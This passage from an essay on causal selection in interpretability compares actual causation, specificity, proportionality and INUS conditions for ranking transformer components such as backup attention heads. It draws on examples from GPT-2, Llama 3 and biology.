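Earlier versions of the definition also allowed W to take values it did not actually have. Halpern gives a case in which a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires another gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and fires. The original version counts A's loading as a cause of death because it lets us suppose that B shot and C did not. The 2015 version does not allow this.

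The definition treats overdetermination differently. If lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough to start a forest fire, then in the simplest model the two together are the actual cause, and each is only part of it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* also describes later accounts by Sander Beckers in which a cause is a necessary element of a set that suffices for the outcome. These accounts bring actual causation closer to INUS conditions.

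### Holding the backup fixed

Suppose a name mover F is active, and a backup B becomes active only if F is off. The model writes the name if either is active. Removing F activates B, so the name still appears. But if the experimenter removes F and keeps B off, as it was in the original run, the name disappears, which makes F an actual cause.

The same test distinguishes preemption from overdetermination:

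| Intervention | F preempts B | F and B are both active |
|---|---|---|
| Remove F | The name stays | The name stays |
| Remove B | The name stays | The name stays |
| Remove both | The name disappears | The name disappears |
| Remove F and hold B at its original value | The name disappears | The name stays |

The first three tests give the same results in both cases. Only the fourth shows whether F was working alone.

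Gong and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 small. They saved the eight backups' outputs from the intact model, removed the three name movers, and pasted the saved outputs back in. The margin fell by a further 0.57 logits, from 2.29 to about 1.72. Holding the backups fixed raised the measured effect of the name movers from 0.28 to 0.85 logits.

Whether the name movers count as an actual cause depends on the outcome being explained. If the outcome is a margin of at least 2, they count on these averages, because removing them leaves the margin above 2 when the backups can respond but lowers it to 1.72 when the backups are held fixed. If the outcome is that the model prefers the right name, they do not count when only the backups are held fixed, because the margin is still positive. The definition also allows the experimenter to hold every other component fixed, including the final rescaling.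 Removing the name movers would then reduce the margin by their full direct contribution of 2.52, to about 0.05, so they would probably count as a cause on some prompts and not on others.

Holding variables fixed can also make something count as a cause when it isn't one. Halpern describes an engineer who flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train would have arrived either way. But if we hold fixed that the train did not take the left track, it never arrives without the flip. The flip then counts as a cause of its arrival. Halpern rejects this result because it is abnormal for a train to stay off the left track when the switch points left.

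It is also abnormal for a backup to stay inactive after the first head is removed, and forcing it to do so may create a combination of activations that no prompt produces. But a strict ban on abnormal situations would arguably also rule out Suzy's throw as a cause, since Billy's accurate throw would normally hit the bottle if hers had not already broken it. The experimenter therefore has to justify what they hold fixed.

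### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Actual causation concerns one occasion, but a researcher may want to know how often a head is needed across many prompts. Pearl defines two probabilities for this, which Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, state in general form. For a head and a name, they are

necessity = P(no name after do(head off) | head on, name written)

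sufficiency = P(name after do(head on) | head off, no name written)

Doctors need further assumptions to estimate such probabilities because they cannot rerun a patient's past with a different treatment. An experimenter can rerun a transformer on the same prompt, but still has to decide which activations count as "on" and "off", which value to paste in for each, and which prompts to sample.

For example, a head might be on for 400 of 1,000 prompts, and the model might write the name on 300 of those. On the other 600, where the head is off, the model writes the name on 200. To estimate necessity, the experimenter turns the head off for the 300 prompts where it was on and the name appeared. If the name disappears on 60, the probability of necessity is 0.2. To estimate sufficiency, the experimenter turns the head on for the 400 prompts where it was off and no name appeared. If the name now appears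 on 280, the probability of sufficiency is 0.7. When a head is often sufficient but seldom necessary, another component can probably substitute for it.

Watson and colleagues also define their own versions of sufficiency and necessity, which resemble the precision and recall of a classifier. If the name appears in 300 of the 400 ordinary prompts where the head is on, sufficiency would be 0.75. If the head is on in 300 of the 500 ordinary prompts where the name appears, necessity would be 0.6. These measures require no interventions on the head, but a head that merely accompanies the real cause would also score high.

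Pearl's probability of necessity is undefined for a backup head that is never on in ordinary use, because no prompts meet the condition "head on, name written". To estimate it, the experimenter would have to remove the first head, and the result would then measure how necessary the backup is in the damaged model rather than the intact one.

### Causal head gating

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) test all of a model's heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, keep the model's weights fixed, and train the gates to make the correct text more likely. A head that makes no difference could end up with any gate value, so they fit the gates three times. The first fit is the starting point for the other two. The second adds slight pressure to open the gates, and the third adds slight pressure to close them.

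| Class of head | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close | Expected effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | Little change |

Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on syntax, commonsense and mathematics. Ablating heads in order of their scores had the expected effects. But when they repeated the procedure with ten random seeds, many heads changed class. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

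| Task | Heads facilitating with every seed, % | Heads facilitating with at least one seed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4 | 68.5 |
| Commonsense | 18.7 | 60.3 |
| Mathematics | 25.3 | 75.0 |

They conclude that the models contain several sufficient circuits with little overlap, and that a head may help or interfere depending on which other heads are active. A head that facilitates with only some seeds resembles an INUS condition, while one that facilitates with every seed may be necessary. Some of the variation between seeds could come from imperfect training of the gates, so a head's change of class does not prove that there is a separate circuit.

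Gating can reveal redundant heads that single ablations miss, because closing one head's gate makes its substitute important. But it does not show which head caused the behavior in the intact model, since a dormant backup can count as facilitating if the fitted gates have closed the head it replaces. In this respect gating is closer to the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions, which allowed other variables to take values they did not actually have.

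### The cost in model runs

A forward pass is one run of the model on one prompt. For GPT-2 small, with its 144 heads, the tests need roughly the following numbers:

| Test | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ablate each head alone | 145 for each prompt |
| Measure growth after removing three known heads | 284 for each prompt |
| Test for an actual cause with one chosen set held fixed | 3 for each prompt |
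| Try every set of other heads that could be held fixed | About 10⁴³ for each prompt |
| Fit a counterweight's line at three doses | 12 for each pair of prompts |
| Estimate necessity or sufficiency for one head | 1 for each prompt, plus 1 for each that meets the condition |

Computing Gong and colleagues' growth scores took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama 3.1 8B, using 48 prompts and a single GPU. Causal head gating trains only one number per head, and each fit takes minutes, but it needs repeated forward and backward passes. Running three fits for each of ten seeds means 30 fits per model and task.

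The three-pass test takes little compute only if the researcher already suspects the right backup, and growth scores require a known set of first heads. Gating requires neither, so a researcher could use it to find heads that seem to replace one another, then hold each candidate fixed to see which was working in the intact model.

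## Where the measures conflict

Specificity, proportionality and INUS conditions can rank the same transformer components differently, and each ranks a different kind of component first. An experimenter also has to supply different information to compute each measure.

| Measure | What the experimenter supplies | Output | Model runs | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of influence | States, their frequencies, an effect, prompts | Bits | States × prompts | Components with many states that lead to many results |
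| Variation of information | The same | Leftover bits (lower is better) | No further runs | Components whose states pair off with the results |
| Proportionality | The same, plus ways to group the states | 0 to 1 | No further runs | Descriptions with no missing or idle detail |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | A high-level model and an alignment | Share of correct predictions | 2 for each swap | Any alignment that predicts the outputs |
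| Isolation | Effects that should stay fixed | Share left unchanged | 1 for each effect and prompt | Components that change nothing else, including inert ones |
| INUS status | n candidate components and a threshold for the behaviour | Yes or no | 2ⁿ for each prompt | No ranking |
| Actual causation | One prompt and the components to hold fixed | Yes or no | 3 for each chosen set | No ranking |
| Stability | A range of background conditions | Share of conditions in which the effect persists | Original runs × conditions | Components that do the same thing everywhere |
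| Consistency | A circuit for each example | Share of each circuit that recurs | A few forward and backward passes for each example | Components that nearly every example uses |

Range of influence, variation of information and proportionality all depend on the entropy of the cause H(C), the entropy of the effect H(E), and the control I(E; do C) (I for short).

variation of information = H(C) + H(E) − 2I

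proportionality = I / (H(C) + H(E) − I)

Conflicts between these three measures therefore come from how they weigh the same data.

### More control but a looser pairing

Suppose the attention head's gate, which lets through one of four equally likely tokens, is open 60% of the time. The content has 1.2 bits of control over the output and the gate has 0.97, so the content is the more specific cause by range of influence. The gate is more specific by variation of information, where lower values mean greater specificity, because it scores 1.2 bits and the content scores 1.77. The two measures disagree in this way whenever the gate is open between 50% and about 71.5% of the time.

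Both components affect the same output, so H(E) cancels when we subtract one variation of information from the other:

VI(content) − VI(gate) = (2 − 0.97) − 2 × (1.2 − 0.97) ≈ 0.57

The content has 0.23 bits more control than the gate, but its pairing is looser because it also has 1.03 bits more entropy. In general, a component with more control has the looser pairing if its extra control is less than half its extra entropy.

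The measures can't conflict in this way over two components with equal entropy when the experimenter varies both in the same experiment. An experimenter could therefore try to avoid the problem by giving every component the same number of equally common states. But the gate has only two positions, so the experimenter would have to test the content with only two tokens. The gate would then rank first on both measures, because the experiment would have removed the variety that made the content a dial.

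### Control never favours the simpler description

Suppose C′ is a coarser description that merges some states of C, and the experimenter keeps the original frequencies. Then

I(E; do C) = I(E; do C′) + I(E; do C | do C′)

The last term, the influence left in the omitted details, can't be negative, so a researcher who maximises control never has a reason to prefer the simpler description over the more detailed one, though the two may tie.

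Proportionality can favour the simpler description even when it loses control. If merging removes d bits of detail and loses ℓ bits of control, some algebra shows that proportionality rises exactly when

ℓ / d < I / (H(C) + H(E))

In Gebharter and Eronen's example with probabilities of 50% and 80%, merging removes 1 bit of detail and loses 0.037 bits of control. Merging raises proportionality here because the loss of control per bit of detail removed is below the threshold of 0.192 / 2.98, or about 0.064.

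The inequality also shows that proportionality trades control against detail at a definite rate. In this example, one bit of control is worth about 15.5 bits of detail. For the head that assigns a probability of 0.85 to the name it carries, it is worth only about 3.5. Simoes and colleagues call this rate β and let the researcher choose it. Proportionality sets it automatically, at a different value for each component, so researchers don't have to justify it.

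### Parts of a sufficient set with almost no control

In the example where a model writes a name if (A and G) or (B and G), an experimenter who sets all three components at random finds that A has about 0.05 bits of control over whether the model writes the name, and G has about 0.55. But both are non-redundant parts of a minimal sufficient set, so an INUS analysis gives no reason to rank G above A.

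Adding more interchangeable heads widens the gap. With ten instead of two, each head has less than a millionth of a bit of control, while G has about 0.99 bits. Each head still forms a minimal sufficient set with G. A component can even have no control on its own and still be an INUS condition. If the model writes "yes" when exactly one of two heads is active, neither head alone has any control, but each belongs to a minimal sufficient set.

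An INUS condition can have 0 bits of specificity, but the reverse conflict cannot occur in an on/off model without randomness where the experimenter sets the components independently. In such a model, any component with more than 0 bits must make a difference in some combination, so one of its states belongs to a minimal sufficient set. Researchers can use INUS status to identify the components a complete account has to include, and specificity to rank them, but if they drop the lowest-ranked components, they may drop every head that carries the name.

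### Control that depends on the prompt

Suppose a feature determines whether the answer is in English or French on every prompt, which gives it 1 bit of control each time. An attention head determines which of 16 names the model outputs, but only on the 40% of prompts that contain a list. The head has 4 bits of control on those prompts and none on the others, for an average of 1.6 bits. It has more control than the feature on average, but the feature's control is more stable across prompts. An experimenter who reports only the average would miss that the head has no control over the answer on 60% of prompts.

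Consistency and specificity conflict in real circuits too. Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur across examples of a task but are hardly specific to it, while neuron circuits are specific but rarely recur. One likely reason is that a head or MLP block carries many features, so two tasks that use different features can share it.

Requiring more consistency leaves too few neurons to account for the behaviour. When Li and Subramani kept only neurons that appear in at least 85% of a task's example circuits, instead of half, the extra damage from ablating them fell from about 51 percentage points to between 5 and 19. Li and Subramani ask whether researchers should instead define a circuit as a "soft" subgraph that varies across inputs. This would preserve the specific neurons, but a researcher would have to describe how the circuit changes from prompt to prompt.

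### Why combining the principles may not be enough

A natural response is to require several properties at once. Weber tests this by asking why biologists single out DNA. Requiring a wide range of influence seems to exclude RNA polymerase, and requiring actual variation excludes tRNA. Together they seem to select DNA and messenger RNA.

Weber objects that the combination still fails when nothing varies, as in reticulocytes. The same problem arises for an experiment in which Matthaei and Nirenberg added an artificial RNA containing only the base uracil to the contents of broken cells, and the mixture then made protein.

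Weber also considers adding Lewis's restriction to fairly small alterations of a cause. Changing a protein by altering one messenger RNA takes a smaller change than replacing many tRNAs, but Weber sees no reason why the size of the change should matter to an explanation. The other addition he considers is Franklin-Hall's account of explanation, which favours causes that make an effect much more robust while adding little descriptive detail. Weber argues that messenger RNA and tRNA do about equally well by that standard.

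Weber applies the principles in order instead of adding up their scores. The procedure is to list the causes, remove those that no biologically normal intervention could vary in the required way, and then choose those with the widest range of influence from the rest. An interpretability researcher could similarly remove components whose control depends on unnatural activations before ranking the others. The researcher would not have to weigh naturalness against bits, but would still have to decide what counts as normal.

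Weber's *Coherent Causal Control* describes causes that stability, proportionality, specificity and actual variation all fail to pick out. Insulin makes organs take up glucose, stimulates the production of fat and inhibits its breakdown. These effects are coherent because together they prepare the body to store energy. Stimulating both the production and the breakdown of fat would make no biological sense. Weber argues that nobody can define this coherence without referring to biological functions.

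Features in a language model may show a similar coherence. A feature that switches an answer into French changes the vocabulary, the word order and the spacing before question marks. An isolation score that requires these to stay fixed would count the changes as side effects, even though correct French needs all three. If the feature left the word order unchanged, it would score better on isolation but be less useful. Weber writes about cells, so applying coherence to features is an extrapolation. A researcher would need to replace biological function with some standard of correct output.

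The list of principles may also be missing something simpler, namely how strongly a cause changes the probability of its effect. In *Searching Probabilistic Difference-Making within Specificity*, Lüchinger (2022) asks whether specificity already includes this. Lüchinger's measure compares how probable each state of the cause is when a given effect occurs and when it doesn't. Across 729 combinations of probabilities, this measure and specificity tended to fall together, but they often ranked two cases in opposite orders.

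| Frequency of the cause's first state | Probability of the effect in each state | Specificity in bits | Difference-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% and 80% | 0.378 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 90% and 10% | 0.358 | 0.56 |

The frequencies explain this reversal. If both states were equally common in each case, the second cause would have more bits too. But Lüchinger also finds reversals between causes with the same frequencies, so frequencies can't explain every reversal. Lüchinger acknowledges that the argument depends on accepting the measure of difference-making.

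### One word for two properties

Another response to the conflicts is that specificity covers more than one property. Weber observes that causal relations can differ in how many states they connect and in how closely those states pair off, and neither property implies the other. A switch that always turns a lamp on or off has only two states, the fewest a cause can have, but they pair perfectly with the lamp's states. The switch is therefore a minimally specific cause by the first property and a maximally specific one by the second.

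On this view, the content has more control than the gate at 60%, the gate has the closer pairing, and there is no further fact about which is more specific overall, so the case is not a paradox. But specificity can then no longer settle every dispute about selection. If DNA scores higher on one property and another molecule on the other, biologists need a separate reason to prefer either.

It would help interpretability to report the bits of control together with the uncertainty left about the effect and about the cause. An engineer may need to know whether "this head is specific" means that the head can produce many outputs or that each output comes from only one of its states.

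### Letting the question and the aim decide

Ross, in *Causal Explanation in Biology*, argues that causal selection is principled because explanations serve definite scientific goals. An explanatory cause must give some control over the outcome. Biologists prefer causes whose control is strong, stable and fast enough for the process they are studying, and they add intermediate causes to make the explanation more complete. Ross recognises that these kinds of control may trade off against each other.

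Ross also requires a precise question, including a contrast. "Why does this patient have pulsing sounds in the right ear?" could mean why the right ear rather than the left, why pulsing sounds rather than a steady tone, or why any sound at all. Each of these questions may have a different answer.

The measures disagree about the content and the gate because the original effect variable combines two questions. Stating the contrast resolves the conflict by separating them. The first question is why the model wrote one of the four tokens instead of the default. Here the effect has only two states, so the gate has 0.97 bits of control and a perfect pairing, while the content has no control. The second question is why the model wrote "Anna" instead of "Boris". The gate was open in both cases, so it belongs to the background, and the content has 2 bits of control and a perfect pairing.

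Making the question precise does not resolve every conflict. It does not determine how many bits of detail a researcher should give up for simplicity, or whether an attention head that works on 40% of prompts is stable enough. Ross's answer is that the kind of control that matters depends on the goal, and once the goal is set, the facts determine which cause provides that control.

*Causal selection in context* tests this division with phenylketonuria (PKU), a genetic disease in which the body can't break down the amino acid phenylalanine. The severity of the symptoms varies finely with how much phenylalanine a person eats, but irregularly with the particular mutation. Diet is therefore the more specific cause of severity. Doctors treat PKU mainly by restricting diet, but biologists still select the gene when they explain the disease.

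Ross could reply that the gene explains why somebody has PKU and diet explains how severe it is, and she lists PKU among the outcomes that need several causes to explain them. That reply would not answer the objection that researchers' aims depend on the causes their methods can find.

This dependence also creates a sampling bias. Philosophers look for principles of selection in successful explanations, which come from fields with good tools for studying particular causes. Interpretability researchers similarly often study tasks with one-token answers because they can measure the effect of patching on a single logit. A measure that works well for names and capital cities may owe part of its success to the choice of tasks.

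Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that what researchers can identify in a model depends on the interventions and inputs they have. Similarly, a magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, but a magnet reveals the difference. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify, for every claim, the quantity it is about, the interventions allowed, and the alternative explanations that the evidence can't rule out.

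### Editing, monitoring and understanding

Three common aims in interpretability call for different properties:

| Aim | What the component has to do | Properties that matter most | What matters less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a behaviour | Change the target and little else | Isolation, stability, and INUS status to find substitutes | Whether its activity is easy to interpret |
| Monitoring a model | Be active when a property is present and inactive otherwise | Input selectivity and stability | Whether it affects the output |
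| Understanding an answer | Account for why the model gave this answer and not another | Range of influence for the chosen contrast, proportionality and INUS status | Side effects on unrelated tasks |

An engineer who wants to stop a model from writing a particular name that either head A or head B can supply has to edit both heads, even though each has only 0.05 bits of control. Ablating G would also work, but might leave the model unable to write any name. Someone who only wants to know when the name is about to appear could monitor A alone, if A is active whenever B is. A researcher explaining why the name appeared should mention both heads and G.

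The best evidence that these aims differ comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which compares two ways of choosing a layer for facts in language models. Causal tracing corrupts the input and finds the layers whose original activations restore the fact. Model editing changes a layer's MLP weights to insert a new fact. How much a layer mattered in tracing was uncorrelated with how well edits to it worked, across several models, datasets and methods.

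The study then tried four variants of the editing task. Tracing results were most closely related to editing success in Fact Forcing, a variant designed to resemble tracing. This supports the idea that a causal measure is informative about interventions like those used to compute it. It also suggests that "causally important" is too vague a property to guide an edit. Li and Subramani add that editing a weight matrix may affect other behaviours if many tasks use it, though they say this applies less directly to methods that modify directions in the activations.

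Sparse autoencoders show a similar division between monitoring and editing. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the encoder, which computes how active each feature is, as a detector, and the decoder, which turns features back into activations, as a generator. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts features by whether they are more sensitive to the input or have more effect on the output, and links earlier disappointing steering results to the choice of features. A feature that detects a topic well can therefore be a poor way to make the model talk about it.

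Joshi and colleagues explain why evidence that is sufficient for one aim may not be sufficient for another. If a classifier can predict from a model's activations that the model will refuse a request, a monitor can use it. Editing also requires evidence that changing those activations changes the refusals. Even that evidence would not establish that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal, or that the edit will work on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's safety training).

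### Explanatory virtues

When no single aim settles the matter, one could ask which explanation is better as science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect virtues from several philosophical accounts, including accuracy, simplicity, unification and fruitfulness (success on data that the researcher did not have when forming the explanation). They regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important for choosing between valid explanations. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would raise

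log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

The formula for hard-to-vary explanations weighs detail against predictive accuracy differently from proportionality. In Gebharter and Eronen's example, distinguishing all four states improves predictions by about 0.037 bits per run. If stating the extra probabilities takes 20 bits, the improvement outweighs the added length after about 550 runs. Proportionality would still favour merging the states after a million runs, because it penalises the detail in the cause on every run and not just once in the explanation. With enough data, a researcher who uses the formula will keep every real difference, however small.

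The formula doesn't specify how to measure complexity. Counting active features in a sparse autoencoder and measuring the length of its description can give different results, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field has yet to settle on a suitable measure. They also accept that virtues can conflict, and suggest looking for explanations on the Pareto frontier, where improving one virtue means giving up some of another. This eliminates explanations that are worse in every respect, but it doesn't settle whether to prefer a short explanation or a more accurate one.

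Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to a similar conflict between three standard requirements for circuits: a circuit should reproduce the behaviour, include everything relevant and contain nothing unnecessary. In the example with A, B and G, the circuit {A, G} reproduces the behaviour but isn't complete until the researcher adds B. B is then unnecessary if the researcher wants the smallest working circuit, but not under the test that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, which asks whether removing a component matters once some set of other components is gone. That test is close to asking whether B is an INUS condition.

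The virtues also have a different purpose from specificity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define them as signs that an explanation is true. But "A helped to write the name" and "G helped to write the name" can both be true, as can claims about DNA and RNA polymerase. Unification and simplicity may favour an explanation that mentions one component over an explanation that mentions another, but they compare whole explanations, so they can't rank components by themselves.

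### Whether a choice relative to an aim is principled

Selecting causes by aim is not principled if "principled" means that everybody must select the same causes whatever they want to know, but few sciences meet that standard. A doctor who wants to relieve the symptoms of PKU and a geneticist who wants to know how people inherit it can choose different causes without either making a mistake.

A weaker standard requires only that a choice could turn out to be wrong. Once an engineer has specified the behaviour to remove, the effects to preserve and the prompts to test, which components best meet that specification is a matter of fact. Another engineer with different preferences would get the same result from the same tests. The engineer has to specify all of this in advance, since isolation scores depend on the list of effects to preserve.

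Researchers can also choose the wrong measure for an aim. Experiments showed that the layers most important for recalling a fact were not the best ones to edit, though it had seemed reasonable to expect that they would be. Ross's claim that facts determine which means serve a goal therefore applies to choosing a measure as well as choosing a component. For editing, researchers can check whether a high score on the measure predicts a successful edit with few side effects. For monitoring, they can count missed cases and false alarms.

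Understanding is harder to test because people agree less about what would count as success. One possible test is whether an explanation helps a researcher make correct predictions. If the explanation is that one head determines which name the model outputs and another determines whether it outputs the name, the researcher should be able to predict what happens when either head is changed on a new kind of prompt. But a long, detailed explanation may pass this test as well as a short one, and the researcher still has to decide how much detail a reader can use.
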